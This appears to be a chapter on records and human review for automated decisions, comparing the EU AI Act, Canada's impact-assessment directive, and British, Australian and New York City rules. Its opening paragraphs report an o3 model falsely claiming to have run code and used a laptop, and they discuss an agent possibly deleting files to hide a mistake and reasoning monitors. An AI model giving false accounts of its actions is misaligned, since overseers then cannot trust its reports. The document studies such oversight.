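A model's account of what it did can differ from what it actually did. Neil Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a research laboratory, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model that had no way to run code. Its output often included false claims that it had run code, and in one conversation it included a claim that the model had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. A list of the tools the model had used would show whether such claims were true, which studying the claims alone would not.

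Suppose DOGE had given an agent access to the full grant applications and told it to read each one. If the agent wrote "having reviewed the application" about the High Point Museum, a log could show whether it had opened the file. Such a log would have been useful to McMahon, who had to rely on testimony to find out that the two men had read only summaries. But it would not show whether anything in the application affected the agent's answer.

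Logs are also better than explanations for working out a sequence of events that involves many agents or lasts for days. METR and other outside investigators used logs to reconstruct the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents.

It is hard to tell from an action log why an agent did something. If a file is deleted, the log entry looks the same whether the agent was tidying up or hiding a mistake. Baker and colleagues' monitor did much better with the model's reasoning than without it, so an investigator should want both the log and the reasoning. However, several AI companies show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which another model may have written. An office that uses such a service can keep a full log of its agent's actions, but not the original reasoning behind them.

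## Laws that require records and human review

Justin Fox kept ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet for his own work, and Cigna counted its doctors' cases to see how fast they cleared them, but neither record was meant to let an outsider check a decision. Several governments now require organisations to record how they use decision software and to have people oversee it. The rules differ in what must be recorded, who must review the output, who may read the records, and what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

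### Logs under the AI Act

The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. An annex lists many of them, including AI that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits, employers use to pick job applicants, and lenders use to score credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, the logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, track its performance after sale, and monitor it in use.

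These purposes concern the system as a whole. A supplier might try to meet them with a log that shows how often a benefits program ran, when it failed and when it was updated, but leaves out the income figure behind a particular refusal. A regulator could reasonably object, because Article 12 also requires traceability that suits the system's purpose. But for most systems the article doesn't specify which fields to log, so the supplier initially decides what to record.

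Article 12 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a railway station against a watchlist. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the result. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. An investigator could therefore start with the names of at least two reviewers, which Uber's drivers did not have.

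This log need only keep inputs that produced a match, so nobody could use it to find out whether the system misses some groups of people more often than others. British police created the same problem when they deleted the images of people their system did not recognise. Police, border and asylum authorities can also skip the two-person check if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 12 defines the people the log must name by referring to that check, so it is unclear whom the log must name when the check does not apply.

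Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and the organisations that use their systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. If the housing office refused an application in March and kept the log for only the minimum period, the log would be gone by October. The office would struggle to justify that period if applicants had a year to appeal, but nobody might question it until an applicant asked for a log that no longer existed. If a contractor runs the software, the office may also control very little of the log.

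### Oversight and explanation

Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. The design must let them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to competent people. Assessors may not change the results of Australia's aged-care tool, which would be hard to reconcile with these rules if the tool counted as AI. But Article 14 requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a government could argue that assessors don't need all of them.

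*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* contrasts the GDPR's test of whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision with the AI Act's additional requirements for the overseer's competence, training and authority. An organisation could meet those additional requirements with well-trained staff and a working override button, even if its staff never disagree with the system. Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 of the AI Act expressly requires most organisations to record what the overseer looked at or why they agreed with the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, advised in its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (May 2026) that organisations should define and document their oversight, with stricter arrangements for riskier uses. That advice comes closer than the two articles to what the Amsterdam appeal court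 wanted from Uber.

Article 86 gives a person the right to ask the organisation that made a decision what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must rely on a listed high-risk system and affect the person significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even when a human made the final decision. It would help an applicant whose bank treats a credit score as one factor among several. It might also have helped the third Uber driver, who got no explanation because somebody had interviewed him. The annex covers AI used to end working relationships, but he would first have had to show that Uber's rule-based fraud program met the legal definition of AI.

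The phrase "main elements" is vague, and a company may try to comply by writing a single paragraph. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so the stricter standard from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should still apply in cases like CK's.

The 2024 text of the act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main duties on suppliers and users. Each country decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies, so a city that loses its logs may be fined less than a bank that does the same. Regulators can demand the logs from a supplier, but the act gives applicants who are refused no general right to see them.

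### What the 2026 amendment postponed

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems listed in the annex, but an amending law entered into force on 27 July, the National Law Review reports. The law moved the start date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

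Legislators explained the delay in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The technical standards for suppliers and the national bodies that would supervise them were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a good reason to delay certification, because a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. It is a weaker reason to let a benefits office go without stored inputs until the end of 2027, since a programmer can save an income figure and a version number without a European standard.

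Organisations also no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, though the amendment still requires them to take measures to support that understanding. Slightly larger companies can now use the simplified form for technical documentation that the act already allowed for small and medium-sized suppliers. The amendment also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) counts this change in data processing among the main ones. It could matter a good deal to a city that wants to test its own model as reporters tested Rotterdam's.

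The wording of the logging and oversight articles is essentially unchanged, but older systems may be exempt from them for longer. The 2024 text exempted high-risk systems already in use on the start date until their design changed significantly, and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has set binding rules for federal departments since April 2020. The Treasury Board, which issued the rules, is the cabinet committee that manages the government's administration. A department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must fill in an impact questionnaire before launch and publish the results.

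The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* measures risk with 65 questions worth up to 169 points, including how long a decision's effects last and whether the system uses personal data. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, measure what the department has done to reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 points, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels. The table combines the current score ranges with the review requirements. The requirements for human involvement come from the directive's April 2023 version.

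| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review before launch | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Human intervention points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | As for Level III |

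Levels III and IV also need higher approval, from the department's most senior official and from the Treasury Board respectively.

Suppose a system scores 94 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 61 of the 77 points for reducing risk, just under the 80% threshold, the score stays at 94. If it earns one more point, the score falls to 79.9 (94 × 0.85), or 47% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. A department with 61 points gets no more credit than one with zero, so the scoring gives it no reason to add an audit trail or a better appeal process if its total would stay below the threshold.

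Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about risk reduction, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for questions about risk, a department that knows little about a contractor's program could get a lower impact level than one that has studied it. Departments should be ready to show evidence for their answers, and outside experts check the questionnaire at Level II and above. Nobody has to check it at Level I, even though a department may have been given that level because it did not know the answers.

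The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a machine-learning system that helps manage employment-insurance work, which scored 30 points and received a low rating, Level I. That rating required neither peer review nor notice to the people whose files the system sorted. The rating may well be right, since officers still recalculate a claim when a client asks about it. But clients have less reason to ask if they don't know that software has affected the order of the work.

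### What the expert reviewers can check

The directive's reviewers may be academics, officials from elsewhere in government, campaign groups or contractors. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they should have at least five years of relevant experience, or a suitable mix of education and work. They should receive source code, audit trails, evidence of bias testing and, where possible, access to the model. They first check whether the questionnaire's answers justify the impact level. If they find discrepancies that require an update, they should wait until the department has dealt with them before continuing.

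This is a serious process on paper, and because it happens before launch, managers would find it hard to explain away a warning about blank pay periods after the first wrongful refusals. But the department picks the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest. The reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results. The senior official responsible for the program considers their report and decides what happens next. The department may publish a summary instead of the report if it has security, privacy or intellectual property concerns, and it is encouraged, but not required, to publish its response.

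The directive's most useful rule for tracing a decision requires a department that uses proprietary software to obtain and safeguard every released version. The government must also keep the right to test those versions, and to let outsiders test them, for an audit, investigation or court case. If a contractor had updated the program since a decision, the department would still have the old version, and an expert could rerun the case if the inputs had also been kept.

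Officials have amended the directive several times. In 2023 they extended it to internal services such as hiring, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes of June 2025 as improvements to transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring. More detailed proposals from November 2024, in the government's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, called for a senior official to approve a summary of how each system met the directive and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview, which would let outsiders see which departments had complied without searching for each system separately.

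### Systems that escape both sets of rules

Canada's directive covers about 97 federal institutions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists some large exceptions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits. The directive also excludes the armed forces and national security systems, though the guide urges departments that use such systems to follow as much of the directive as they safely can. Software from before April 2020, such as the visa officers' spreadsheet tool Chinook, which dates from 2018, is exempt unless a department has significantly changed it.

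Plain calculations and rules taken directly from legislation are also exempt. A program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age limit does not replace anyone's judgement. The exemption is reasonable for an age limit but risky for anything that only looks like arithmetic. Robodebt's averaging should count as replacing judgement under the guide's test, because compliance officers had previously reviewed the files. But the department that wanted to use it would have been the first to apply the test, and could easily have described the averaging as a calculation.

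Robodebt would have fallen more clearly outside the AI Act. The act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Version 4.2 of the housing program, with its rule about blank pay periods, would probably be outside the act as well. The omission is serious for tracing decisions because simple rules have caused some of the largest errors. Canada's directive covers more kinds of software than the AI Act but fewer organisations. The AI Act applies to banks, employers and city governments, but it does not cover the same mistake made with an ordinary formula.

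### One system under both sets of rules

To compare the records, suppose the housing office replaces version 4.2 with a trained model that scores each application from 0 to 100. A clerk sees the score and confirms or rejects a recommended refusal. The model counts as AI, so the EU's high-risk rules would apply if a European city used it after December 2027. For Canada, suppose a federal department used it and the questionnaire rated it Level III. The table uses Canada's April 2023 text and the 2024 version of the AI Act, except where the amended provisions are quoted above.

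| | European city | Canadian department |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Supplier's technical documentation and risk management file; the city's assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Published questionnaire; expert review or summary; analysis of effects on different groups; senior approval |
| For each refusal | Automatic log of relevant events, with few required fields | Documentation of the decision; traceable input and output data |
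| On the clerk's review | Assignment of oversight to competent people | Evidence that a person made the final decision |
| Software | Description of the system and its versions | Every released version of the contractor's software |
| For the applicant | Notice that the city uses AI, and an explanation if she asks | Notice beforehand, and an explanation with the refusal |
| Who can inspect | Regulators | Government auditors, investigators, courts and authorised outsiders |
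| After a breach | Fines, if the country applies them to public bodies | Measures against the department or its staff |

Suppose the model repeats the old mistake because the program that prepares its data still converts a blank pay period to weekly pay. The Canadian department should be able to find the error by running the stored version on the stored income. The European city could do so only if the supplier had chosen to log the inputs and the conversion happened inside the system that the log covers. But the Canadian applicant cannot require the department to run this test. She gets an explanation, and if it only repeats that her income was too high, she needs an auditor or a judge to look into the case. The European applicant could complain to a regulator with the power to demand records.

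Neither set of rules expressly requires an office to record the clerk's opinion before she saw the score or the time she spent on the case, or to keep a sample of correct answers. An office could comply with either and still be unable to tell whether its clerks catch any mistakes. The directive does require departments to monitor outcomes, but lets them choose the method.

### Britain's public records and its 2025 data law

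The British government publishes descriptions of its algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record has a short summary for the public and a longer section on who owns the tool, why they use it, what data it needs, how people oversee it and what could go wrong. In February 2024 ministers made the standard mandatory for central government departments and planned to extend it to some other public bodies. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

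Departments were slow to publish records at first. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 as of January 2025, nearly a year after the announcement. Departments have published more since, but nobody has a full list of the tools that should have a record, so the share that do is unknown. Councils and police forces can take part voluntarily, departments may withhold sensitive information, and the standard is a government policy that carries no fines.

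A record also describes a tool, not the individual decisions made with it. An applicant could learn from it that a department scores claims with software and that officials can override it, but not whether an official opened her file. The record is still useful, because someone who does not know that an algorithm exists will not ask what it did.

The main British rule on human involvement is now in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, according to the law firm Fasken (2025). Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it. When organisations assess whether a person was meaningfully involved, they must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers may define meaningful involvement further by regulation. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the regulator's guidance requires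 a reviewer with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can challenge it.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's councils with the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review has two roles in British law. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations may also have to provide it. The new act makes the first role less important because it allows most automated decisions that do not use sensitive data. A company that may automate openly has less reason to pay staff to click "approve", but it must tell those affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

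This approach has some merit, because a company that admits that software made the decision leaves a truer record than one that adds a clerk's name to every refusal. But a person then reviews a decision only after a complaint, so people who never complain get no review. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of recruitment software that scores 500 CVs overnight and gives a manager a shortlist of 10. She glances at it and invites all 10 for interview. People could disagree about whether she was meaningfully involved in choosing them, but she had no part in judging the other 490 applicants, who may not know that there is anything to contest.

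### Disclosure in Australia

Australia's Freedom of Information Act already requires agencies to publish a description of their decision-making powers, as far as practicable, and the rules and procedures they use. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner checked what 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions had put on their websites.

All 23 agencies had published something under the scheme, but most of it revealed little, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published guidelines or policies on its use. The four that disclosed it included Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, and the health department behind the aged-care tool, so disclosure does not show that a system works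 well.

The Commissioner found outside evidence that two further agencies automated decisions. One stated on its website that it did not use AI without human oversight, but its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could be true, because a fee calculator need not be AI, but it would still have misled readers about whether software made decisions alone. The Commissioner therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning, and list the decisions it affects.

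The review covered 23 agencies that were allowed to automate, whether or not they had done so. Some of the 19 whose websites mentioned no automated systems may therefore have had none to disclose. Nobody can tell from the websites alone which of the 19 have no such system and which have failed to disclose one.

From 10 December 2026, many organisations covered by Australian privacy law will have to disclose in their privacy policies any software that makes, or substantially influences, decisions that seriously affect people. According to Mondaq, they must also describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. These disclosures will help if agencies word them specifically, but readers would learn little from a statement that an agency "may use automation to improve services".

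### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The central figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose the 500 CVs in the example came from 300 men and 200 women, and the software shortlisted eight men and two women. It selected 2.67% of the men and 1% of the women, so the ratio for women is 0.375 (1 ÷ 2.67). US employment agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. With only ten people on the shortlist, chance might explain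 the result, so an audit should use far more data.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.375 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. It can sometimes use data from several employers that bought the same tool, so the published ratio may not describe the employer a candidate applied to.

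For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough to be covered by the law, and if it decides that it does not, it has nothing to publish. The absence of a report therefore proves neither compliance nor a breach, and the researchers called this state "null compliance".

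Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people working in or around these audits. Auditors said they had trouble getting data from employers and software suppliers. The law was also unclear about which tools it covered and who counted as independent, so employers and suppliers could decide much of what it meant in practice.

Enforcement has not filled the gap. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city department in charge. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors could not see inside the companies either, so they could not confirm these cases, but such a large difference suggests that the department did not check thoroughly.

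### Paperwork and small offices

Critics of these laws can draw on much of this evidence. A department can improve its impact score by answering questions well, and an employer can buy an audit that doesn't oblige it to do anything. Staff who would otherwise test a model may spend their time describing it. Ben Green's objection to human oversight applies to records too, because a published assessment can make a weak system look safe.

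The objection about paperwork is strongest where nobody checks the documents, and weaker for records that someone can test against other evidence. An expert can run a stored version of a program and may get a result the department dislikes, whereas a statement that the department "takes fairness seriously" is just paperwork. Lawmakers who want less paperwork could cut requirements to describe policy before requirements to store inputs, program versions and outcomes.

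Small organisations object that compliance is harder for them. A bank can spread the cost of a compliance team over millions of customers, while a town housing office may have six staff and no lawyer. The AI Act partly addresses this with a simplified form for smaller suppliers. But a family that wrongly loses its rent subsidy is no better off because the office was small, so it makes more sense to adjust the work than to exempt the office. Suppliers can do most of the work, since a contractor can build logging into a program once and sell it to a hundred towns. The AI Act broadly divides the duties this way, though the town must still appoint an overseer and give her time to read files.

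Canada avoids the problem by leaving towns out of the directive, which also leaves their residents without its protection.

Weak penalties are a bigger problem than small budgets. New York City can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.375 has to publish evidence that a rejected candidate's lawyer could use. If it publishes nothing, it risks a fine that the city seldom seeks. The employers with the worst results therefore have the most reason not to publish, and the few reports that appear probably show better results than average.

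Larger fines would help only if inspectors could find the employers that should have reported. An easier first step, in New York and in Australia, would be to require an answer from everyone the law might cover, including those with nothing to disclose. An employer would have to state that it uses no covered tool, or name the tool and explain why the law does not apply. An honest employer could do this in a few minutes, and inspectors would have a dated statement to compare with the company's software contracts.
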